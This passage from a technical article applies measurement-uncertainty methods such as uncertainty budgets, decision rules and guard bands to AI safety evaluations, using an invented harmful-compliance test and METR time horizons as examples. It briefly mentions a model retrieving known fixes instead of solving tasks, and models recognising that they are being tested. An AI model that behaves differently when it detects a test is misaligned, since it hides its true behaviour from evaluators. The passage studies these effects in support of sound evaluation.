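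Test settings can also inflate scores. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, examined successful solutions by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that the model had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it in 63% of them. When Cursor blocked access to the project's history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The drop was much smaller than the share of retrieved fixes, so the model could apparently have solved many of those tasks anyway.

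A symmetric ± misrepresents an error that can only go in one direction. Suppose better prompts could raise a capability score by anything from 0 to 6 points. Writing "±6" would suggest that the true value is as likely to be lower as higher, and would leave the estimate uncorrected. If every value between 0 and 6 is equally plausible, the evaluator should add 3 points to the score and include a standard uncertainty of 6/√12, or about 1.7 points, for the remaining error.

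Correcting a result for one of these errors requires evidence of the error's size, which can come from repeating part of the test with much stronger elicitation. It is often better to remove the cause, as Cursor did by blocking access to the project's history.

If the evaluator knows only how large the error could be, it can report a bound. For its biological tests of Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported the highest score from several versions of the model saved during training, as an estimate of the model's capability ceiling. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With five equally able versions and a standard error of 3 points for each score, it would exceed their true level by about 3.5 points on average. Overestimating capability is the cautious error for a capability gate, but the highest score still does not account for better prompts or tools that nobody has tried.

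If the model recognised the test in a share a of its responses, and all of those would otherwise have been harmful, the true rate of harmful responses could be as high as the measured rate plus a. In the invented test, the corrected rate is 2.98%, so this upper bound would exceed the 5% gate if a were more than about 2%. Assuming that all of those responses would have been harmful is pessimistic, and a test with more realistic requests would give a better estimate.

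If the evaluator has no basis for a correction or a bound, the report should name the error, give its likely direction and state that the ± excludes it. The hypothetical developer does this for test recognition because it has not measured how the model behaves when the model believes the requests are real. Widening the interval by an arbitrary amount would wrongly suggest that the error had been measured.

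### Comparing laboratories

An evaluator may overlook a source of error altogether. Metrologists look for such omissions by having several laboratories measure the same object. AI evaluators can do this with a model, as the international network of government AI institutes has done in joint tests. If two laboratories report results x₁ and x₂ with expanded uncertainties U₁ and U₂, a common check is

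E = |x₁ − x₂| / √( U₁² + U₂² )

A value above 1 suggests that at least one laboratory left something out of its uncertainty estimate, or that the two laboratories measured different things.

According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, xAI's Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with xAI's own scaffold than with a public one. With the benchmark's 500 tasks, the expanded uncertainty from sampling is at most about 4.5 points. If two laboratories had reported these scores with only sampling uncertainty, this check would give an E of at least 2.2. Their results could disagree even if both had calculated their error bars correctly, because neither error bar would include the effect of the scaffold.

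When laboratories' scores disagree, they can exchange transcripts and grade each other's. If the scores then match, the graders caused the difference. If the scores still differ, the laboratories should compare model versions, scaffolds, time limits and the treatment of refusals. The Fable 5 results show why the treatment of refusals matters.

Agreement between laboratories is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the laboratories may share errors. Two teams that use the same autograder will share its grading errors, and a model that recognises a public benchmark in one laboratory will probably recognise it in the other. A comparison can reveal errors only in the parts of the pipeline that differ, so at least one laboratory should use its own grader, prompts and scaffold, with the same definition of the measurand.

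## Combining the parts in an uncertainty budget

The developer in the invented test now has a corrected harmful-compliance rate of 2.98% and four standard uncertainties, for sampling, the autograder, population mismatch and the test settings. Metrologists' standard method for combining such uncertainties comes from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which JCGM publishes and calibration laboratories follow.

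### The GUM method

The tester starts by writing a *measurement model*, an equation that links the measurand to everything that affects the result. For the invented test it is

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) + d₁ + d₂

where p is the true rate, q the share of responses that the autograder marked as harmful, and Se and Sp the autograder's sensitivity and specificity. The term d₁ is the effect of any difference between the test's mix of topics and the public's, and d₂ is the effect of the test settings. The developer's best estimate of both is zero. They belong in the model anyway, because the developer doesn't know that they are exactly zero.

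The next step is to correct every systematic effect of known size. The fraction in the equation is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which lowered the rate from 3.5% to 2.98%. If the developer had evidence that the test settings made the measured rate 0.3 percentage points too low, d₂ would be 0.3.

Each input then needs a standard uncertainty and a *sensitivity coefficient*, c, which is how much the result changes per unit change in that input (its partial derivative). This coefficient is unrelated to the autograder's sensitivity. The coefficients are 1/J for q, (1 − p)/J for the specificity and −p/J for the sensitivity, where J is again the denominator, 0.84.

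| Input | Estimate | Standard uncertainty (points) | Sensitivity coefficient | Effect on the result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share marked harmful | 3.5% | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
| Autograder's specificity | 99% | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.51 |
| Autograder's sensitivity | 85% | 3.57 | −0.035 | 0.13 |
| Topic mix | 0 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Test settings | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |

The coefficient of 1 for the topic mix assumes that the developer's limits of ±1.5 points apply to the true rate. If they applied to the share marked harmful, the coefficient would be 1.19 and the effect would be 1.03 points.

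Finally, the tester adds up the variances:

u² = Σ cᵢ²uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼuᵢuⱼrᵢⱼ

The first sum covers every input and the second covers every pair of inputs, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero and u is the square root of the sum of squares. Squaring makes the largest terms dominate, so an uncertainty one quarter the size of another contributes only a sixteenth as much variance.

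### The budget for the invented test

The uncertainty budget lists the results by source. The two autograder terms combine to 0.53 points.

| Source | How the developer estimated it | Standard uncertainty (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Type A: scatter of 400 responses, adjusted for topics | 1.51 | 65.6% |
| Autograder | Type A: 600 human labels | 0.53 | 8.1% |
| Population mismatch | Type B: plausible topic mixes | 0.87 | 21.8% |
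| Test settings | Type A: ten runs in each of ten set-ups | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| **Combined** | | **1.86** | **100%** |

The combined standard uncertainty is √(1.51² + 0.53² + 0.87² + 0.40²) ≈ 1.86 points, around an estimate of 2.98%. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

Sampling accounts for about two thirds of the variance, so the developer would reduce the uncertainty most by adding requests on new topics. With 800 requests on 80 topics, the combined uncertainty would fall to 1.53 points. Unlimited requests on the original 40 topics would reduce it only to 1.55, because the result would still depend on which topics happened to be chosen. Even unlimited requests on unlimited topics would leave 1.09 points from the other three sources, more than a third of the measured rate. Eliminating the settings term would reduce the total only from 1.86 to 1.82 points, so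 testing more set-ups is hardly worthwhile.

The total of 1.86 points excludes errors that the developer could not estimate or that fall outside the definition of the measurand. Their sources are the model recognizing that it is being tested, attackers concentrating on the weakest topics, languages missing from the test, and any difference between the autograder's mistakes on this model's responses and on the calibration set. The developer lists these next to the budget because readers would otherwise assume that the total covers them.

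### When the result is skewed

With the usual coverage factor of 2, the expanded uncertainty is 3.72 points and the interval runs from −0.7% to 6.7%, even though a rate cannot be negative. The formula treats the measurement model as a straight line near the estimate, and multiplying by 2 assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. Both assumptions become doubtful when the uncertainty is large compared with the estimate's distance from a natural limit such as zero.

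JCGM's supplement to the GUM recommends *Monte Carlo simulation* for such cases. A computer draws a random value for each input from the distribution that describes it. For the invented test, these distributions could include a skewed one for the share marked harmful and a rectangular one for the topic mix. The computer then calculates a result from the measurement model and repeats the process many thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which can be longer on one side than the other. The simulation needs no sensitivity coefficients, but the tester still has to choose sensible distributions. A topic effect that can subtract 1.5 points from a rate of 1% will produce negative rates in a simulation too, so the developer should express it as a percentage of the rate.

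A gamma distribution, a skewed curve that never falls below zero, can replace the bell curve for a quick check without simulation. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives an interval from about 0.5% to 7.6%. The upper end, which matters most for a safety gate, is almost a percentage point higher than the simple formula gives, but both intervals contain the 5% gate.

### Errors that move together

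The budget assumes that errors from different sources are unrelated. The assumption is reasonable for sampling and the autograder, because the developer calibrated the autograder on responses from other tests. It is less reasonable for the autograder and the topic mix. If the autograder misses harmful responses more often on the topics the public favours, both errors make the measured rate too low. A correlation of 0.5 between these two terms would raise the combined uncertainty from 1.86 to 1.98 points.

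Correlation matters more when a developer combines several scores from the same test. Suppose a compliance score is the average of three metrics, each with a standard uncertainty of 2 points. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average has an uncertainty of 1.15 points. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty rises to 1.63 points. If every pair has a correlation of −0.3, the errors partly cancel and the uncertainty is 0.73 points.

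In *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov studied a score that combines accuracy, explainability and robustness. Earlier work had reported this score without any uncertainty. All three metrics use the same test sample, so an unusual sample can affect them all at once. To capture this, the researchers used a *paired bootstrap*, in which they drew a random sample of the test cases with replacement, recalculated all three metrics on it, and repeated this 2,000 times. They could then calculate the covariances from how the metrics varied together across the repetitions. Bootstrapping each metric separately would not capture these covariances.

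They then tested both approaches in simulations where they knew the true score. They ran each of nine scenarios 1,000 times, varying the number of test cases from 100 to 800 and the correlations between metrics. The 95% intervals from the paired bootstrap contained the true score 94.1% to 97.1% of the time. Intervals built as if the metrics were independent contained it 80.2% to 99.8% of the time. These intervals were too narrow when the correlations were positive and too wide when they were negative.

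Testers can't easily guess the sign of a correlation in advance. On data about German loan applicants, the correlation between one model's explainability and robustness was 0.60 when the researchers tested robustness by adding random noise to the inputs, and −0.21 when they swapped extreme high and low values instead. In most of their main results for these data, assuming independence changed the width of the interval by 3% or less. The effect was much larger when they multiplied the scores of two models tested on the same 300 applicants. The combined score was 0.827, with an interval from 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming independence gave an interval from 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow.

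When a score equals its lowest component and one component is clearly the lowest, small errors in the others don't affect the result, so correlations don't matter. When two components are nearly tied for lowest, neither the GUM formula nor the ordinary bootstrap is reliable. In one case, the bootstrap interval was 27% narrower than the formula's, and neither was guaranteed to be right. Sokolov and his co-authors advise looking at the interval for each component instead. The same applies to any safety gate based on the worst of several category scores.

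### The uncertainty certificate

A regulator who sees only the final score cannot use the covariances, so the same paper proposes an *uncertainty certificate*, modelled on the calibration certificates that accompany measuring instruments. The certificate is a signed, dated, machine-readable record that identifies the model, software version, dataset and test sample. It contains the estimate for each metric, the covariances, the combined score and its interval, and records how the tester calculated the interval, including the random seed and the method used to disturb the inputs.

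The paper's example is a certificate for a simulated AI agent that goes through one check before it acts and another afterwards. The score is 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. The certificate also gives the interval calculated without the correlation between the checks, so a reader can see at which thresholds ignoring the correlation would change the decision.

Each certificate has a date by which the tester must repeat the measurement. In the example, this is ninety days after issue, a choice the paper does not explain. An expiry date suits an instrument that drifts slowly, but a language model can change overnight when its developer adds a classifier, as happened with Claude Fable 5, so its certificate should also lapse whenever the system changes. The certificate's interval covers only sampling and the random disturbance of the inputs. A signature shows that nobody altered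 the record, not that the tester considered every source of error.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Published AI evaluations rarely have a full uncertainty budget. One of the best documented cases is the *time horizon*, which METR has used since March 2025 to track the abilities of AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that a model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. Length is the time a human expert needs, and the model is usually several times faster. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

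The version of the test that METR used until November 2026 has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

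METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h the model's 50% time horizon, and β the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). To stop large families from dominating, METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family.

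The interval comes from a *hierarchical bootstrap*. METR repeatedly draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Like the clustered standard error, this method accounts for related tasks. Attempts at the same task are also closely related. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either passed all its attempts at a task or failed them all. They would have expected about 60% under the standard curve with independent attempts.

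### Why a few long tasks matter so much

In December 2025, METR reported a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Two and a half months later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Earlier intervals typically ran from about half the estimate to about double it, but the upper end for Opus 4.6 is 5.5 times the estimate.

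To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 tasks longer than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four that it solved reliably, and never solved the other five. When a bootstrap sample contains few of those five, it has little data to lower the fitted success rate on long tasks, so the estimated horizon becomes very long. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so an upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation to tasks more than twice as long as any that METR tested.

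The shallow slope of the curve makes this worse. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The fitted success rate therefore falls slowly, from 80% at that length to 50% at 12 hours and 37% at 30 hours. This makes what the GUM calls the sensitivity coefficient very large. A change of 5 percentage points in the success rate near the 50% crossing moves the horizon by about 40%.

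METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," as quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. For a model in that range, the notice is more informative than a central estimate.

The interval for one model also gives little information about the difference between two. METR notes that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller error bars, because the models attempt the same tasks and tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Here the covariance reduces the uncertainty in the difference, as it did when the developer in the invented test compared two versions on the same requests.

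### Assumptions outside METR's interval

In March 2026, METR published a table of the sources of uncertainty it considered most important in its time horizons. The version below also shows whether the published interval includes each source.

| Source | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately | Yes |
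| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher | No |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually small, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models | Partly, through the choice of tasks |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models (0 to 60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0 to 50%) | No |
| More complex statistical models | Unclear | Unclear | No |

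METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Public tasks make up about 15% of the suite, and a developer could have trained a model on them. Leaving them out lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

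The shape of METR's curve also affects the estimated horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon of a model near the top of the range. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better.

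On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had biased results in the same direction. The software had penalized steep curves, and removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The bootstrap could not have revealed this error because it applied the same penalty to every sample.

METR concluded that reasonable alternative methods generally gave results inside its intervals. Nguyen and Fithian later found exceptions among older models when they let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and their estimates for some models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Their curves also predicted results on unseen task families better than the standard curve did. An interval may therefore cover the effect of most modelling choices for one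 AI model but not for another.

METR was least sure about the human times. It estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of the true value, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of about 4. Random errors this large tend to exaggerate the length of the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated it. METR measured this effect with *SIMEX*, a method that adds extra noise to the data and extends the resulting trend backwards to estimate the result without noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is itself very uncertain, since in repeated simulations, noise of about the size already in the data raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

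A rough budget for Opus 4.6 shows the effect of including noisy human times. Horizons vary by factors, so the budget uses natural logarithms. The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours then corresponds to a standard uncertainty of about 0.64. METR's range for the effect of noisy human times, a reduction of 0 to 60%, gives 0.26 if every value in the range is equally likely on the logarithmic scale. The two combine to 0.70, which makes the interval only 8% wider. The estimate itself moves much more, from the published 12 hours to about 7.6 after correction, which would take it below a gate set at ten hours.

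The correction may still be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, reanalysed the human times to include people who had tried a task and failed. METR ignores failed attempts because people often failed for unrelated reasons. Counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would offset much of the reduction from SIMEX.

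In ErnestScribbler's results, including the uncertainty in each task's human time widened the intervals by only 14%, because independent errors largely cancel over many tasks. An error that affected every task equally, such as one from hiring people who are faster or slower than the typical expert, would not cancel. If it were as large as the differences between individual people, it would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

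The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any single model. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, since an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. METR has long regarded this trend as more important than any single model's horizon, but a pass/fail gate depends on the single model's horizon.

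On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks can constrain the upper end of the curve, but they are expensive to time, and METR already relied more on estimates for its longest tasks than for short ones. The new tasks may therefore replace some of the sampling uncertainty with uncertainty about how long tasks take people, which the bootstrap had not included.

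### Whether Type B estimates are just guesses

METR's range of 0 to 60% is a Type B estimate, and so is the ±1.5 points for the topic mix in the invented test. Many researchers distrust such figures. A standard error is calculated from the data, while the 1.5 points came from staff who judged several topic mixes plausible, and other staff might have said 0.5 or 3. Squaring the figure and adding it to measured variances produces a total with two decimal places, and a reader cannot tell how much of it was judgement. A developer who wants to pass also has an incentive to choose a small value.

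The usual reply is that leaving a source out of the budget is the same as entering zero for it, and zero is often clearly wrong even when the right value is uncertain. Leaving out the topic term would reduce the combined uncertainty in the invented test from 1.86 points to 1.65. The smaller figure would look more objective, but only because the calculation assumed that the public asks about the 40 topics in exactly equal proportions.

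Type A estimates can be unreliable too. A standard deviation from ten readings is uncertain by about 24%, even when the readings are independent and follow a bell curve. The developer's figure of 0.40 points for the test settings came from an experiment whose results were also consistent with 0.25 or 0.77. The GUM warns that a Type A estimate from few observations may be no more reliable than a Type B one, and it treats both types the same way once the tester has expressed them as standard deviations.

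The history of physics partly supports the sceptics. In 1913, Robert Millikan published a value for the charge of the electron with a stated uncertainty of about 0.2%. It was 0.6% too low, three times the margin, mainly because he had used an inaccurate value for the viscosity of air. In 1941, Raymond Birge reviewed the measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 km/s, give or take 4. The value accepted today is 299,792 km/s, which differs from his by about four times his stated margin. Several measurements from the preceding years had agreed closely with one another, but all were too low.

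These cases were part of a wider pattern. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values and found that scientists had consistently underestimated their errors. They compared this with the overconfidence that psychologists find when people estimate probabilities. If physicists misjudged the systematic errors of instruments they had built themselves, AI evaluators are unlikely to do better with test users they have never observed.

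But the stated uncertainties in the historical record were mostly too small, and omitting the judged (Type B) part would have made them smaller still. Millikan trusted an input too much, as METR does when it calculates its interval as if the human times were exact. The record is therefore a reason to make Type B estimates larger and to check them, not to leave them out.

The developer can check how much the result depends on judgement by recalculating the total with the Type B terms doubled. In the invented test, this raises the combined uncertainty from 1.86 to 2.40 points. Without the Type B terms, it is 1.65. If the decision would be the same at all three values, the staff's judgement about topics didn't determine it. If the decision would change, the developer should collect better data on what the public asks before relying on the result. It also helps to report the two components separately,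 as particle physicists do with statistical and systematic uncertainties. The developer could report 2.98% with 1.65 points of uncertainty from data and 0.87 from judgement.

The argument about entering zero also applies to the developer's own budget, because the 1.86 points include nothing for the effect of test recognition. A Type B estimate of that effect would need some basis, such as experience with similar tests, and the developer has none. Until it has one, it has to state next to the result that the effect is excluded.

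## Deciding pass or fail near the threshold

The developer in the invented test has an estimate of 2.98%, a standard uncertainty of 1.86 percentage points and a gate of 5%. To decide whether the result passes, the developer needs a *decision rule*, set in advance, for how to account for uncertainty. The main reference on such rules is JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the committee that publishes the GUM. The speed radar example comes from this guide, which OIML also issues as one of its own.

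### The probability that a model meets the gate

A measurement can't prove that a true value is below a limit. It can give a *conformance probability*, which is the probability, given the measurement, that the true value meets the requirement. For an upper limit T, an estimate y and a standard uncertainty u, the formula is

conformance probability = Φ( (T − y) / u )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression in brackets is the distance from the estimate to the limit, counted in standard uncertainties. The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the tester knew little about the true value before measuring it.

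OIML's guide gives the example of a Zener diode, an electronic component that lets current flow backwards beyond a certain voltage. The specification requires this breakdown voltage to be at most −5.40 V. A measurement gives −5.47 V with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 V, which puts the estimate 0.07 V, or 1.4 standard uncertainties, below the limit. Assuming a normal distribution, the diode has a 92% chance of meeting the specification.

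In the invented test, a developer who used the raw rate and counted only simple sampling error would calculate (5 − 3.5)/0.92 ≈ 1.63, which gives about a 95% chance that the model's true rate is below the gate. The corrected rate and the full uncertainty budget give (5 − 2.98)/1.86 ≈ 1.09, or about 86%. The chance that the model breaches the gate is then about 1 in 7 instead of 1 in 20, even though the corrected rate is lower. The bell curve is a rough approximation for a rate this close to zero, but the skewed gamma curve gives 87%.

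### Three decision rules

Under *simple acceptance*, the acceptance limit equals the threshold, so any measured rate up to 5% passes. A model measured at exactly 5% has an even chance of having a true rate above 5%.

Under *guarded acceptance*, the measured value must clear the gate by a margin, the guard band:

acceptance limit = T − k × u

The factor k depends on the conformance probability the rule requires. It is 0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90%, 1.645 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a guide from the British body that accredits laboratories, applies this to the same diode. If the buyer tolerates at most a 0.5% chance of accepting a bad diode, k is 2.58 and the acceptance limit moves from −5.40 to −5.53 V. The diode, measured at −5.47 V, then fails, although it probably meets the specification.

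Under *guarded rejection*, the acceptance limit lies beyond the gate, and the tester declares a breach only when the evidence is clear. If a radar has 2% uncertainty, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h would issue tickets only from 107 km/h. OIML's guide has a similar example for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that some animals also produce naturally. The threshold is 2.00 µg/L, but the laboratory treats a sample as suspect only from 2.37 µg/L. It estimated its standard uncertainty of 0.20 µg/L from ten samples, so it multiplied this by 1.83 instead of 1.645 to achieve 95% confidence.

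For the invented test, a 95% rule gives a guard band of 1.645 × 1.86 ≈ 3.06 points. The table shows the resulting limits and verdicts, and the chance of passing for models with three different true rates. For simplicity, u is held at 1.86 points for all three rates.

| Rule | Acceptance limit | Verdict at 2.98% | True rate 2% | True rate 5% | True rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 5.00% | Pass | 95% | 50% | 5% |
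| Guarded acceptance | 1.94% | Fail | 49% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Guarded rejection | 8.06% | Pass | over 99% | 95% | 51% |

The model passes under simple acceptance but fails under guarded acceptance. It had 14 marked responses out of 400, and guarded acceptance allows at most 10. The model probably meets the gate despite this failure, but the evidence is weaker than guarded acceptance requires.

The limit of 1.94% is slightly too strict, because a lower rate would have a smaller sampling uncertainty. Recalculating u for each result would raise the limit to about 2.1%. UKAS points out that testers can fix an acceptance limit in advance only if they already know the uncertainty. Otherwise they have to calculate the conformance probability for each result.

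The phrase "95% confidence" can also mean two different rules. If the whole 95% coverage interval must lie below the gate, the guard band is about 2u and the acceptance limit is 1.28%. The chance of a breach is then at most about 2.5%, because half of the remaining 5% lies beyond the safe end of the interval. When JCGM wrote its guide, 2u was the default in ISO 14253-1, a standard for manufactured parts. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) lists the 2017 edition of that standard with a guard band of about 1.65u. A gate's definition should therefore include the multiple of u or the maximum risk of a false pass.

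### Who bears the risk

Guarded acceptance shifts the risk of error from the consumer to the producer, and guarded rejection does the opposite. Metrologists also call simple acceptance "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of wrong decisions.

ILAC was the international association of bodies that accredit laboratories. Global ACI replaced it on 1 January 2026, according to NATA's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026). ILAC assigned the risk of a wrong verdict to whoever receives the verdict, because the recipient specifies the decision rule. This makes sense for a factory that pays a laboratory to check its instruments. In many AI safety evaluations, however, the developer sets the limit, runs the test and receives the verdict. The public bears the harm from a false pass without having agreed to the rule, so calling simple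 acceptance "shared risk" would be misleading in those cases.

Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, treat evaluating uncertainty as technical work and choosing the decision rule as a business decision that depends on costs. OIML's guide calls that choice a business or policy decision, and for a safety threshold that protects the public it is mainly policy. Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021), which advises chemical laboratories, recommends guard bands to make either correct acceptance or correct rejection more likely, so whoever writes the rule must first decide whether a false pass or a false fail is worse.

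Simple acceptance also needs a condition on the uncertainty. In UKAS's example, the measured value is 0.5 and the permitted range is −1 to 1. The conformance probability is practically 100% if the standard uncertainty is 0.1, but 37% if it is 2 and 8% if it is 10. A rule that ignores uncertainty passes the item in all three cases. UKAS rejects the argument that a customer may knowingly accept this risk, because nobody can say how large it is.

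The usual remedy is to cap the uncertainty. One of ILAC's example rules allows simple acceptance only if the expanded uncertainty is less than a third of the tolerance limit. A third of the 5% gate is 1.67 points, and the invented test has an expanded uncertainty of 3.72 points, so it is too imprecise for the developer to declare a pass under this rule. Testing more requests would not be enough, because the sources of uncertainty other than sampling would still leave an expanded uncertainty of 2.18 points.

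### The undecided zone

A rule may allow more than two outcomes. If the developer combines guarded acceptance with guarded rejection, a measured rate up to 1.94% is a pass, a rate above 8.06% is a fail, and any rate in between is undecided. The undecided zone is about 6 points wide, which is more than the gate, so the developer can decide only clear cases with a test of 400 requests.

ILAC describes a version that splits the undecided zone at the threshold into a "conditional pass" and a "conditional fail". The invented model would get a conditional pass. Because the risk of error near the threshold is still up to 50%, the rule has to define what a conditional pass permits. Otherwise, a developer may treat it as an ordinary pass. In one of its diode examples, UKAS accepts items with a conformance probability of at least 95%, rejects those at 90% or below, and treats the rest as undetermined.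 Under these limits, the diode at 92% is undetermined, and the invented model at 86% would fail.

ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), the standard known as ISO 10576, recommends a procedure with two stages:

1. The tester measures once and calculates an uncertainty interval. If the whole interval is on one side of the limit, the tester declares a pass or a fail and stops.
2. If the interval contains the limit, the tester measures again and combines the two results. If the new interval still contains the limit, the result is inconclusive.

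The invented test's interval runs from −0.7% to 6.7% and contains the 5% gate, so the developer would go on to the second stage. If a second test, with 400 requests on 40 new topics, gave the same rate, the combined uncertainty would be 1.53 points and the interval would run from about −0.1% to 6.0%. The result would still be inconclusive, although the conformance probability would rise to about 91%.

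The second stage gives acceptable models near the threshold a better chance of passing, but ISO acknowledges that it also makes a false pass slightly more likely. For a model just over the threshold, a single test with a 95% interval gives a false pass about 2.5% of the time. Two independent tests of equal size raise this to about 4.2% if the tester averages the results, or 4.9% if only the second result counts at the second stage. ISO allows both methods but recommends a single stage if the extra risk is unacceptable.

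The standard gives no rule for inconclusive results, so for an AI gate, someone must decide in advance how to handle them. A cautious default is to keep the stronger safeguards until the evidence is sufficient, much as OpenAI took precautions while it was unsure about Astra.

### Planning a larger test

The budget also shows how large a test the developer needs. For a conformance probability of 95%, u may be at most (5 − 2.98)/1.645 ≈ 1.23 points, which is a variance of 1.51. The autograder, the topic mix and the test settings already account for 1.19, so sampling may contribute 0.32. It contributes 2.27 with 400 requests, and its variance falls in proportion to the number of requests, so

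n ≈ 400 × 2.27 / 0.32 ≈ 2,800 requests

This calculation assumes that the estimate stays at 2.98% and that the developer adds new topics with ten requests each, for a total of about 280 topics. Adding requests only on the original 40 topics could raise the conformance probability to about 90% at most.

Reducing another source of uncertainty may take less work. If better data on what the public asks halved the component for population mismatch, sampling could contribute a variance of 0.89, and about 1,000 requests would be enough. More requests alone could not satisfy a rule that required 99%, because the rule would need a u of 0.87 points and the other three sources already add up to 1.09.

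A test with exactly 2,800 requests has an acceptance limit of 2.98%, the same as the expected result. If the true rate is 2.98%, the new estimate is as likely to be above the limit as below it, so the model has only about an even chance of passing. Halving the population component while keeping 2,800 requests would raise that chance to about two in three. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a safer model or a much better test.

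### Repeated testing until a pass

Unlike running a larger test planned in advance, repeating a test until the model passes makes a wrong pass more likely. Under the 95% rule, a model just over the gate passes a single test about 5% of the time, but its chance of passing at least one of 14 independent tests is more than half. The risk is higher under simple acceptance. A model with a true rate of 6% passes a test of 400 independent requests 23% of the time, as calculated earlier, and passes at least one of three such tests 54% of the time.

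To prevent this, the decision rule should set a maximum number of tests. The developer should combine all the results for the same model, instead of using the best or the latest, and publish the number of tests. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before measurement, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one.

If the developer changes the model between tests, it can't average the new results with the old ones, because the changed model is a new item. If the developer adjusts the model until it refuses the 400 test requests, the measured rate will fall further than the rate for requests from the public. The developer therefore needs to test each new version on requests it has not used to improve the model.

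### Several gates at once

A model may have to meet separate thresholds for cybersecurity, biology, self-harm and other subjects. *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* (Kuselman, Pennecchi and colleagues, 2020) covers the equivalent problem in chemistry, where a material has several components, each with its own limit. Even if every component passes its own assessment, the decision about the material as a whole still carries a total risk of being wrong.

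Suppose a model passes five gates, each with a conformance probability of 95%. If the errors are independent, the probability that it meets all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To reach 95% overall, the developer would need about 99% at each gate. Given the invented test's uncertainty, this would lower the acceptance limit from 1.94% to 0.67%.

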